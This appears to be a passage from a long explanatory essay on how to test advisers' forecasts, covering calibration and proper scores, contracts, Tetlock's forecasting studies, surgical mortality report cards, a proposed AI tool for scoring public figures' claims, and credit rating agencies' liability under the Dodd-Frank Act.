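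Nobody could write down such a theory by hand. A frozen computer program that forecasts from past data comes closer, since a tester could run it on histories that never happened. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the sequences that expose an ignorant forecaster form a set that is large in a topological sense, which doesn't mean that any of them is likely. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that for any finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant forecaster can choose her theory so that she would almost certainly pass under every one of them. Some versions of the test would fail her in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn that the wait can be extremely long.

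Sandroni's theorem also puts no limit on how much computation the ignorant forecaster might need. In 2009, Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that treats the outcomes as an encoded large number followed by a list of its factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who hadn't given it a high probability. Someone who knows the process that produces the data already knows the factors, but an ignorant forecaster would have to find them. Much commercial cryptography relies on factoring large numbers being too slow to be practical. The test is quick to run because checking the factors only takes multiplication.

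Nobody will use this test on a meteorologist, because rainfall doesn't come in the form of coded arithmetic. But it does show that a test can take far more computation to fool than to run. That gives no protection when fooling a test takes little computation, and the bookkeeping method for passing a plain calibration test takes very little.

### Comparing one forecaster with another

Clients can usually compare advisers, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging one alone. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) consider the months in which one forecaster puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement continues, at least one forecaster will turn out to be miscalibrated. Their "cross-calibration" test checks every such combination of forecasts. A forecaster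 who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever her rivals do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside her fails for all but a topologically small set of ways the world might work.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, use a simpler method. The client multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and prefers the forecaster with the larger product. This amounts to comparing total log scores. The method picks out the informed forecaster unless the other one's forecasts were close to hers in all but a limited number of periods. Unlike with Feinberg and Stewart's test, the client can also calculate in advance how long a record he will need.

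An ignorant rival can't cheat here for the same reason that Oz can't fake enormous returns. If Ann states the true probabilities, her rival's product divided by hers behaves like the value of a fair bet that starts at 1, so he has at most a 5% chance of ever getting 20 times ahead, however he randomises. Oz can fool his clients because a factor of 1.34 is enough to impress them. Ann may not need long to build a convincing lead. If she correctly sorts days into 10% and 90% chances of rain, after about eleven days she will typically be 20 times ahead of someone who says 30% every day.

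A forecaster can therefore pass a calibration test and not beat a rival on a proper score. The coin-tossing forecaster can push her calibration error close to zero without getting better at telling the days when the event will happen from the days when it won't, so she may still score about 0.21, no better than someone who says 30% every day.

A score of 0.21 is hard to interpret on its own, however. It is the best possible score if every day really has a 30% chance of rain, and a poor one if the weather follows a pattern that the forecaster missed. Foster and Vohra make this point about the log score. Proper scores are good for ranking forecasters, but to judge whether a lone forecaster is as good as she could be, the client would have to know beforehand how predictable the weather is, and then he would hardly need her.

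A ranking has its own weaknesses. If none of the candidates knows anything, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method will still pick one of them. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test, which two ignorant forecasters can both pass only on a topologically small set of outcomes. But it sometimes fails a forecaster who knows the truth, and it assumes that the ignorant ones don't coordinate their guesses. Foster and Vohra point out that an adviser who knows both her rival's method and how the client will compare them is again facing a test she knows in advance. She can at least copy her rival and tie. Collecting forecasts before anyone sees the others makes copying harder.

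Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, find a fault in each method. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's can occasionally choose the wrong forecaster even when the other one is exactly right. Feinberg and Stewart's never does, but it can still choose neither forecaster after an event that one considered possible and the other had ruled out. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test avoids both faults by sometimes choosing neither forecaster and by using an infinitely long record. They argue that infinite tests are a useful step towards designing practical ones.

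### Contracts that protect the client anyway

A penalty for failing a test doesn't get round the impossibility theorems, because it can't separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones if both can pass equally often. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a client who pays for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if his test rejects it. Suppose he pays 1, and the test rejects truthful forecasters 5% of the time. An informed forecaster who cares only about her average earnings will accept any penalty below 20. An ignorant forecaster who can pass equally often will accept the same penalties, and a penalty above 20 will drive both of them away.

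The client may not need to tell skill from luck or trickery. In *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, Olszewski and Pęski (2011) note that he wants good decisions, and that identifying experts is only a means to that. Their client has a default action he would take without advice. He offers the adviser a choice of contracts that differ only in the length of a grace period, during which he can't dismiss her. After that period, he dismisses her for good if his average gain from her advice, compared with the default, ever falls below the cost of her time. Until he dismisses her, he pays her for her time and adds a small share of his gains.

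Suppose a correct call gains the client 1, a wrong one loses him 1, and the adviser costs 0.2 a day. An expert who is right 70% of the time leaves him 0.2 a day better off on average. She could still have an unlucky start, so she will choose a long grace period. With 200 days, the chance that her advice has gained him less than 0.2 a day by the end of the period is about one in a thousand. An ignorant adviser can accept the same contract, but she will either lose the job after the grace period or keep it by giving advice that turns out well. In the long run, the client does almost as well with an expert as he would if she had no reason to mislead him, and an ignorant adviser leaves him at worst slightly worse off than having no adviser.

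The adviser never has to pay the client, and Olszewski and Pęski show that she can also be free to leave at any time. A record of results and the ability to stop listening protect the client. They compare this to how meteorologists must reach a certain Brier score before other measures of performance affect their pay.

The weakness of the main result is that it holds only in the long run. An ignorant adviser who is right half the time loses the client 40 over those 200 days, but that loss counts for nothing because the result assumes an infinitely patient client and averages over an endless future. For any client who cares more about this year than the distant future, Olszewski and Pęski prove that no set of contracts can come arbitrarily close to this ideal. If the adviser's share of the gains is small, she loses too little from bad advice for the client to be safe. If it is large, she takes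 too much of the benefit of good advice. As the client becomes more patient, he can get close to the ideal if he can rehire advisers he has dismissed, but not always if dismissal is permanent.

So these contracts suit a weather service or a trading firm that acts on advice every day, but they don't help a patient who is deciding once whether to have an operation.

A client who sees how both the advice and his default action turn out can protect himself without a contract. In 1957 James Hannan proved that someone with several sources of advice can combine them so that, in the long run, he does as well on average as if he had always followed the best one. The usual method is to rely more on whichever source has done better so far. With two sources, here the adviser and the default action, and results graded from 0 to 1, a standard version keeps the expected shortfall from the better source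 below √(ln 2/(2n)) per round after n rounds, or about 0.019 after a thousand. The client never has to decide whether the adviser is an expert, but he does have to learn what the option he rejected would have produced, so the method doesn't work for decisions such as whether to have surgery.

Some contracts can keep ignorant advisers from applying, if the client knows how well a guesser would do. Suppose someone who hasn't studied an event has an even chance of calling it correctly, while an expert who does some research can call it correctly 90% of the time. The client pays 1 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one, and making the call takes time that an adviser could sell elsewhere for 0.6. A guesser expects to earn only 0.5 and stays away, while the expert expects 0.9 and accepts as long as her research costs less than 0.3. Advisers pay no damages for a wrong call and risk only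 their time.

If the event were 80% likely and everyone except the client knew it, guessers would apply as well. The contract also excludes honest experts on unpredictable subjects, whose best answer after research is still 50%. Sandroni's theorem therefore doesn't cover this contract, because it applies only to tests that pass anyone who states the true probability, even when that probability is 50%.

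## What happened when human advisers were scored in public?

The best-known attempt to score expert forecasts kept the experts' names secret. For almost twenty years, ending in 2003, Philip Tetlock collected predictions from about 280 volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) counts about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts the rating for each outcome separately.

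The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. Tetlock divided the experts into two groups. The "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, often called events certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. The "foxes" drew on many sources, often said "maybe", and sometimes beat the simple rule. Gardner and Tetlock report that qualifications, political views and access to secret information did not separate the groups, so a client could not have used credentials to tell which experts to trust.

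Such a client would also struggle to grade most public predictions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who was wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or will still happen.

Forecasters had less room for excuses in the IARPA tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of precise questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could get a good Brier score by answering easy ones.

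The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, picked its superforecasters each year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions. If they had just been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the following year. The project also put them in elite teams, so working together may explain part of their lasting advantage. Many people now publish testable predictions because of Tetlock's work, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how researchers compare these predictions with AI forecasts.

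Earlier psychology experiments suggested that holding people responsible for results tended to make their judgement worse, and that people did better when they had to justify how they reached a decision. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied more than a thousand forecasters over ten months, randomly assigning them to answer for their reasoning, their results, both or neither. They found that answering for results had long-term benefits. Time may explain the difference, since someone who answers many questions over ten months can learn from her mistakes.

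Governments often judge forecasters on a single failure. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how politicians blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm, which encourages symbolic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers recommend accuracy measures that both political parties accept in advance.

### Weather forecasters

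Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning from a record. They make explicit predictions, find out within days whether they were right, and can't influence the weather or skip a difficult day. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best calibrated professions studied, alongside professional bridge players. The forecasters in Brier's small 1950 sample were much less well calibrated, but forecasting has changed in many other ways since then, so scoring can't explain all of the improvement.

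In the United States, government forecasters became well calibrated with little legal exposure. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims based on misrepresentation or discretionary decisions. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court cited the exclusion for discretionary decisions in overturning damages for the families of fishermen who drowned in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to predict. Forecasters may still have something at stake, since their pay can depend partly on their scores. But the weather service is good evidence that advisers can become well calibrated without owing damages for their mistakes.

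### How risk adjustment works

Surgeons, unlike weather forecasters, can turn down difficult cases. In 1913, Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, asked whether surgeons who thought too much about mortality would fail to do "desperate operations which we should do" (quoted in Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, 2017).

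New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990. It added rates for individual surgeons soon afterwards, and Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states used risk adjustment to avoid penalising surgeons for taking very ill patients. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded facts such as age, diabetes and a recent heart attack. The sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths among a surgeon's patients. If a surgeon's expected number is six and four patients die, her ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.67, which is better than average.

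The surgeon can usually see more than the recorded data the model uses. Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 4% chance of dying, but she can tell that half of them have a 2% chance and the other half 6%. If she operates on everyone, she should expect eight deaths, as the model predicts. If she refuses the frailer half, the model predicts four deaths and she should expect two. Her ratio of actual to predicted deaths should fall from 1 to 0.5, although her surgery is no better.

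*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment accounted for everything the surgeons knew about them. A mediocre surgeon may do nearly as well as an excellent one on healthy patients, and so can hide the difference by operating only on them. A surgeon can also have a bad year by chance. If she operates on 100 patients, each with a 3% chance of dying, she has about an 8% chance of losing six or more, at least twice the expected three. One such year could ruin her reputation, while an unusually good year would help it much less. Results for sick patients are also harder to predict, so operating on them makes a terrible year more likely.

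Surgeons can also improve their ratios by making patients look sicker on paper. *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack, 1999) describes a survey in which 58% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they or an employee collected the data. When asked what most needed improvement, 40% named the manipulation of risk factors. Honest mistakes were also common, with 45% choosing the wrong definition of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition.

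### The patients who did not get surgery

Early studies of these "report cards" found that fewer bypass patients died after publication. But the death rate would also fall if surgeons stopped operating on the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues therefore also studied everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack and was covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they have no control over who goes to hospital with a heart attack.

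For both groups, they compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in the rest of the country. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every state equally. They measured how ill patients already were by the dollar value of their hospital care in the previous year. Even the raw figures from before and after publication show the pattern.

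| Change in average hospital spending in the year before admission, 1990–1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The average severity of heart-attack patients' illness rose at a similar rate everywhere, but that of bypass patients fell in the two states that published results. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that publication reduced bypass patients' average severity by about 4% to 5%.

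Heart-attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients, those who hadn't been in hospital in the previous year. Sicker patients, those who had, became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a usual rate of 9.4%. More of them also died in one version of the analysis, but another showed no clear change. The healthier patients did slightly better, though their care cost more.

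Dranove and colleagues then repeated the older kind of analysis on their own data, counting only bypass patients, and found that deaths within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. The policy looked successful in this analysis, although it had looked like a failure when they counted everyone who might have needed surgery.

With only two states in the test, something else that happened in both could have affected the results. The main findings held in a comparison with just three neighbouring states, although the rise in costs was no longer statistically clear. Shahian and colleagues call the measure of severity, which is based on past spending, idiosyncratic. Past spending is a crude guide to someone's health, but a surgeon can't exaggerate it on a form. The study also covers only the first few years, and publication may have done more good later, once hospitals had time to improve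 and patients had time to learn which ones were better.

Publishing results by illness may avoid the problem. California and Wisconsin reported deaths among everyone with a given condition, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures by refusing to operate on a patient it had already admitted. Dranove and colleagues found no solid evidence of selection of patients in those states, and heart-failure rates after heart attacks fell there by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. The researchers hadn't expected these reports to have much effect, because the reports used less detailed medical data, so this result is only suggestive.

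### What surgeons said and what the records show

Burack reports that 104 of New York's 150 cardiac surgeons answered a survey in 1997, and that 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice hadn't changed, so some may have seen these refusals as exceptions. Shahian and colleagues put the share who refused a patient at 67%.

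*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) quotes a different result, apparently from the same survey, that 66% of surgeons would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published deaths for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair, so this comparison helps separate fear of a bad rating from ordinary caution about dangerous operations.

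Refusals may also have affected some racial groups more than others. Shahian and colleagues describe a study by Werner and others, which found that the gap in bypass rates between white and black patients in New York widened by two percentage points after publication, compared with other states. The gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points.

Hospital records suggest that refusals were not widespread enough to stop high-risk surgery from growing. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of New York bypass patients with an expected death rate above 7.5% rose from 804 to 1,391. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study by Hannan and others in which risk-adjusted deaths fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. More generous recording of risk factors could explain some of both changes. Part of the improvement was also national, since deaths after bypass among Medicare patients fell by 33%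 in New York and by 19% across the country, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. The Medicare study also found that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for surgery, which is evidence against mass refusals.

Shahian and colleagues conclude that doctors do refuse risky patients because results are published, but that the evidence is much stronger for angioplasty than for surgery. In one study they review, heart-attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published angioplasty results, had 19% lower odds of receiving the treatment than patients in nearby states that didn't. Those who received it were less likely to die, but heart-attack patients as a whole were more likely to die. Dranove and colleagues had found the same pattern for bypass surgery.

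New York's public scores later excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that doctors then performed more angioplasties on these patients and fewer of them died in hospital. This is some of the best evidence that public scoring had been keeping patients from treatment that could save them.

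### Named surgeons in England

Britain began more gently in 2003, when the heart surgeons' professional society published only whether each surgeon met its standard, a death rate within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. This was very lenient. If an average surgeon would lose six of 300 patients, a colleague would have to lose about eighteen to fail. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes how *The Guardian* then used freedom of information law to obtain and publish surgeons' death rates. Publication became compulsory in England in 2013.

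Patients in England seem to have fared better when doctors' results were made public. Shahian and colleagues describe a study of 25,730 bypass patients in north-west England between 1997 and 2005. Deaths fell from 2.4% to 1.8% even though the expected death rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, which suggests that surgeons were taking on sicker patients. Kelham and colleagues studied more than 120,000 angioplasty patients in London between 2005 and 2015. They found that publishing named doctors' results, which began in 2012, was associated with a 35% fall in deaths within 30 days, and they saw no sign that doctors were avoiding risky patients.

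Both studies compared a region with its own past, so improvements in medicine could explain some of the change. They also counted only patients who received treatment, a weakness shared by the early New York studies. The rising risk among those patients makes large-scale refusal less likely, but it doesn't show how many others doctors turned away. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure because they don't compete for patients as American doctors do. They also note that emergency patients rarely choose their doctor in either country.

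Some English surgeons may have ignored the figures. Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues interviewed five surgeons at one hospital for *Professional autonomy and surveillance* (2019). One said that he never looked at his own results and that their publication had not affected him.

In their 2026 review, Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting has modestly improved some outcomes, and that its most consistently documented side effect is the avoidance of risky patients. They didn't formally grade the quality of the studies, so the conclusion depends on their judgement. They recommend reporting on teams or hospitals instead of individual surgeons, and showing how uncertain each rating is. A hospital's rating would also depend less on luck, because it covers more patients.

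### Did anyone use the records?

New York's ratings contained useful information. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who chose a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Yet good performers did not gain market share. Heart specialists, who usually refer patients to a surgeon, rarely used the ratings. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) found that 94% of the specialists surveyed in 2011, twenty years after the state began publishing surgeons' results, had heard of the ratings. Only 25% said the ratings had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71% hadn't discussed them with a single patient.

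Some patients did respond to the ratings. Cutler and his co-authors found that poorly rated New York hospitals lost relatively healthy patients in the 1990s, perhaps because those patients had more time to choose. The same hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates later improved. Surgeons with the highest death rates were also much more likely than others to retire or stop practising after each report. It isn't clear from the figures whether they left because of embarrassment, pressure from their hospitals or something else. But a public record may be able to drive out bad advisers even if most clients never read it.

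Employers and insurers had more reason to read the ratings, because they choose doctors for thousands of people at once. Dranove and colleagues say that many insurers and groups of large employers used published death rates when choosing doctors and hospitals for their networks. Large organisations aren't always so careful, though. Gardner and Tetlock recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young army statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

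### Using AI to score public figures

Tetlock needed volunteers, and New York had to make hospitals report their results. AI could be used to score people who never agreed to take part. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group concerned with preparing society for advanced AI, proposes a "reliability tracking" tool that would appear in web browsers.

The tool would collect a public figure's past statements, sample specific claims, date them and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. The tool would then rate the person separately on each kind of claim and attach warnings to people with poor records. Readers could look up the individual judgements behind each rating.

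Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, depending on how many claims the tool checks and how thoroughly. A useful record might need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The cost may be too high for one reader, but it is cheap if many people use the same assessment. Forethought says that the technology is more or less ready and that early prototypes exist.

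Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. Suppose a commentator says that a war "might" break out, and the tool gives equal weight to 10% and 90%. The average Brier penalty is 0.41 whether or not war breaks out, while a commentator who says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. This would give commentators a reason to be precise, though they could still complain that the tool had misread them.

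When people disagree about the facts, Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust, or mark the subject as controversial. If users choose their sources, the same politician could have an excellent record for one voter and a terrible one for another, so the rating would no longer follow a fixed rule. Marking subjects as controversial would leave voters without a rating on the subjects they argue about most. The tool would also track who deletes old claims and who makes interesting ones, to discourage people from deleting embarrassing statements or saying only safe, dull things.

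Forethought expects that persuading people to use and trust the tool will be harder than building it, and New York's experience with surgeons supports that. It suggests starting with customers who have money at stake, such as finance firms that trade on companies' statements. People with bad ratings would have a reason to attack the tool, set up friendlier rivals or sue. Forethought thinks it would help to publish the full method and make clear that the ratings are only the method's results. The record keeper could still be liable for publishing them, and defending one libel case could cost more than scoring thousands of people.

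## Did legal liability improve advice that already had a public record?

Credit rating agencies offer a rough test of what liability adds to a track record, because outsiders could already check their ratings when the US Congress made the agencies easier to sue. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade". A 2006 law requires agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to file statistics on how their ratings have performed.

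Serino and Kraemer (2025) report in *Default, Transition, and Recovery*, S&P's study of its own ratings, that all but one of the rated companies that defaulted in 2024 had been speculative grade at the start of the year. Figures like these show that ratings separate riskier companies from safer ones, but they don't show calibration, because a letter grade isn't a probability. They also lack a baseline. The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023) argues that anyone with a financial data subscription could publish ratings that correlate with defaults by following market prices and the news.

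The record also gave little warning about mortgage-backed securities, which had a short history when agencies gave many of them top grades before the 2007–08 financial crisis. The companies selling the securities paid for those grades. Agencies earned 90% to 95% of their revenue from such fees in the decade before the crisis, according to *Credit Rating Agency Reform* (Guo, 2016).

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

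Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010. Until then, agencies had usually persuaded courts that ratings were opinions, which the US constitution protects as free speech. An investor had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the Act, the investor need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, or to check the facts with independent sources. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to bring fraud cases, and let it suspend an agency's registration for a class of bonds that the agency had rated inaccurately.

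Another section made agencies liable as experts, like auditors, for false statements in the documents that companies file when they sell new bonds. The liability applied only if an agency let the company quote its rating, and the agencies refused. Treasury & Risk's *Raters Strike Before Ink Is Dry* (2010) describes how the refusal froze the market for asset-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of loans, because the documents for those securities had to include a rating. The day after the Act became law, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit that it could leave the ratings out. That November the SEC extended the permission indefinitely, according to the law firm Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter*. The 2023 petition was still asking the SEC to withdraw the permission.

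The easier standard for lawsuits took effect immediately, but investors hardly used it. By 2016, Guo could find only a handful of complaints against agencies since the Act, and none relied on the new standard. The agencies had promised in their codes of conduct to investigate reasonably, so an investor had to identify a specific breach, usually without seeing the agency's internal documents. Guo adds that the new standard may even be stricter than one that federal courts in New York already used. Under the New York standard, it could be enough to allege that an agency had access to information contradicting its public statements.

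The Act therefore increased the threat of liability more than liability itself. A threat can still change behaviour, and Guo cites the law professor John Coffee's view that the mere prospect of having to hand over documents would make agencies cautious.

### Ratings before and after the Act

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 until the Act with 8,019 from then until May 2012. All were for bonds of American companies outside finance. They used statistical models to test whether a company with the same debts, profits and share-price volatility received a worse rating after the Act than before it.

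After the Dodd-Frank Act increased rating agencies' legal liability, the odds that a bond received a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative-grade bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability by about 14 percentage points. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.654% on a downgrade, compared with 1.023% before the Act, while their reaction to upgrades did not change. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies lowered ratings to protect their reputations, and that investors took downgrades less seriously as a result.

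If this explanation is right, false warnings should have increased most in industries where Fitch is a weak rival, because Moody's and S&P have more future income to protect there and so more reason to guard their reputations. In the quarter of the sample where Fitch had the smallest market share, the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high after the Act. Elsewhere they were only 1.35 times as high.

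The Act covered every agency at once, so this before-and-after design had no unaffected group for comparison, unlike the study of surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania. The economy was also recovering. Before any adjustment, the share of ratings that were false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%. The increase appears only after the model adjusts for companies' improved health, which predicted a larger fall. If agencies had learned from the crisis that a given amount of debt was riskier than they had thought, the effect of that lesson could show up in the model as an effect of the Act.

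"False warning" is also too harsh a term for these ratings. If an agency correctly judges that 100 bonds each have a 4% chance of defaulting within a year, about 96 of its ratings will count as false warnings. Because defaults are so rare, nearly every speculative-grade rating counts as a false warning. The figures of 1.19 and 1.84 therefore describe almost the same event, and the gap between them shows how much the estimated effect depends on the model. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study couldn't test whether the Act reduced missed warnings, the mistake Congress most wanted to prevent.

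Dimitrov and colleagues checked whether the business cycle could explain their results. The changes in ratings and false warnings remained after the researchers allowed for economic output and share prices. When they repeated the analysis around the 2001 recession, they again found stricter ratings and more false warnings, which suggests that recessions may explain part of the main result. But in 2001 the change had no clear connection with Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades much as before. The comparison between industries is therefore their best evidence that the Act itself mattered.

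### A different starting point reverses the result

The "before" period in this study included a crisis, when investors react strongly to downgrades. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam separated the crisis from the calmer years before it. They studied 1,180 downgrades between 2003 and May 2014, and divided the bonds between simple companies and complex ones, which are harder to rate. The ranges below come from three measures of complexity: whether the company was in finance, how many lines of business it had and how many places it operated in.

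| Average change in bond price on a downgrade | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple companies | −0.50% to −0.53% | −0.96% to −2.11% | −0.73% to −0.96% |
| Complex companies | −0.46% to −0.52% | −1.43% to −2.33% | −0.10% to −0.31% |

Downgrades were less informative to investors after the Act than during the crisis. Downgrades of simple companies were more informative after the Act than before the crisis, but Jankowitsch and colleagues found no clear change for complex companies after adjusting for other differences. The years before the crisis are probably the better comparison, though they were boom years and the period after the Act was a recovery.

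Even the improvement for simple companies may not be due to liability. The Act also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Those rules had given investors a reason to want high grades, accurate or not. Insurers and mutual funds still had such reasons afterwards, and the improvement came mainly from bonds that they held little of. The threat of lawsuits increased for all the bonds at the same time, so it doesn't easily explain this difference.

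Another change that autumn could have made downgrades less informative. The SEC removed the agencies' exemption from a rule that bars companies from sharing important information selectively. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) reports that agencies then relied more on public information when downgrading companies. Downgrades based on public information are less likely to surprise investors.

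Some studies found that ratings improved. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (Ferreira, Landsman and colleagues, 2022) found that agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, mainly in industries where lawsuits were common. Upgrades then became less likely to end in a reversal or a default. The Act had little effect on downgrades. The SEC never put expert liability into practice, but the easier standard for lawsuits and the SEC's new powers did take effect. The 2023 petition is therefore only partly right to object that the study assumes an increase in liability that the SEC never put into practice.

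Toscano, in *Does the Dodd-Frank Act Reduce the Conflict of Interests of Credit Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P with Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. After the Act, S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's but also more accurate, meaning that large changes and reversals were less likely. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with defaults, because an agency can also avoid reversals by changing its ratings slowly.

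### How one-sided penalties distort a warning

Investors may sue over a good rating if the company fails, but they have little reason to sue over a bad rating if the company survives. The Act makes agencies liable for careless investigation, not for wrong ratings, but a court is unlikely to examine the investigation unless somebody has lost money. An agency can therefore protect itself by rating pessimistically as well as by investigating carefully.

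Suppose a false warning costs an adviser 1 unit and a missed warning costs her 9. If she thinks the risk is q, the expected cost is 1 − q if she warns and 9q if she stays silent, so she does better to warn whenever q exceeds 10%. Her client hears the same warning whether she thinks the risk is 11% or 95%.

To calculate the effect on a whole set of ratings, suppose an agency rates 1,000 bonds and knows that 700 have a 1% chance of default, 200 have a 5% chance, 80 have a 20% chance and 20 have a 60% chance.

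| Cost of a missed warning (false warning = 1) | Agency warns above | Bonds with a warning | Default rate with a warning | Default rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 60% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 28% | 1.9% |
| 49 | 2% | 300 | 13% | 1.0% |

As the penalty for missed warnings rises, a warning becomes weaker evidence of danger and the absence of one becomes stronger evidence of safety, even though the agency has the same information in every row. Part of the improvement in upgrades that Ferreira and colleagues found could therefore come from agencies requiring stronger evidence before upgrading, without any better analysis. In *The Rules of the Rating Game*, an earlier version of their paper, Jankowitsch and colleagues found that markets anticipated upgrades more after the Act. They suggest that agencies had become reluctant to upgrade because they could be sued only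 for being too optimistic.

A lower threshold for warnings can be right for a particular client. Someone who loses nine times as much from a missed danger as from a false alarm wants a warning once the chance of danger reaches 10%. But investors differ in how much risk they can bear, so a penalty that courts set will suit only some of them. If the adviser states a probability, each investor can apply their own threshold.

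A proper score can also punish missed disasters severely without creating this bias. Under the log score, an adviser who says 1% gets a penalty of 4.61 if the event happens, while one who says 10% gets a penalty of only 0.11 if it doesn't. Yet someone who believes the risk is 1% has an expected penalty of 0.056 if she says so and 0.127 if she says 10%. One-sided liability has no penalty for exaggerating the danger, but the log score adds a small one in the 99 cases out of 100 where nothing happens, and together these outweigh the reduction in her penalty in the one case where the event happens.

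Rating agencies can lose business by giving low ratings, because the companies they rate are also their customers and prefer high ones. That pressure existed long before the Act, so some extra pessimism may have brought ratings closer to what the agencies believed. Liability would work like the deduction in Boutilier's scheme, which cancels an adviser's interest in the decision, but only if the expected cost of lawsuits matched the value of pleasing customers. Nobody designed the penalties to match, and they could easily be too small for one kind of bond and too large for another.

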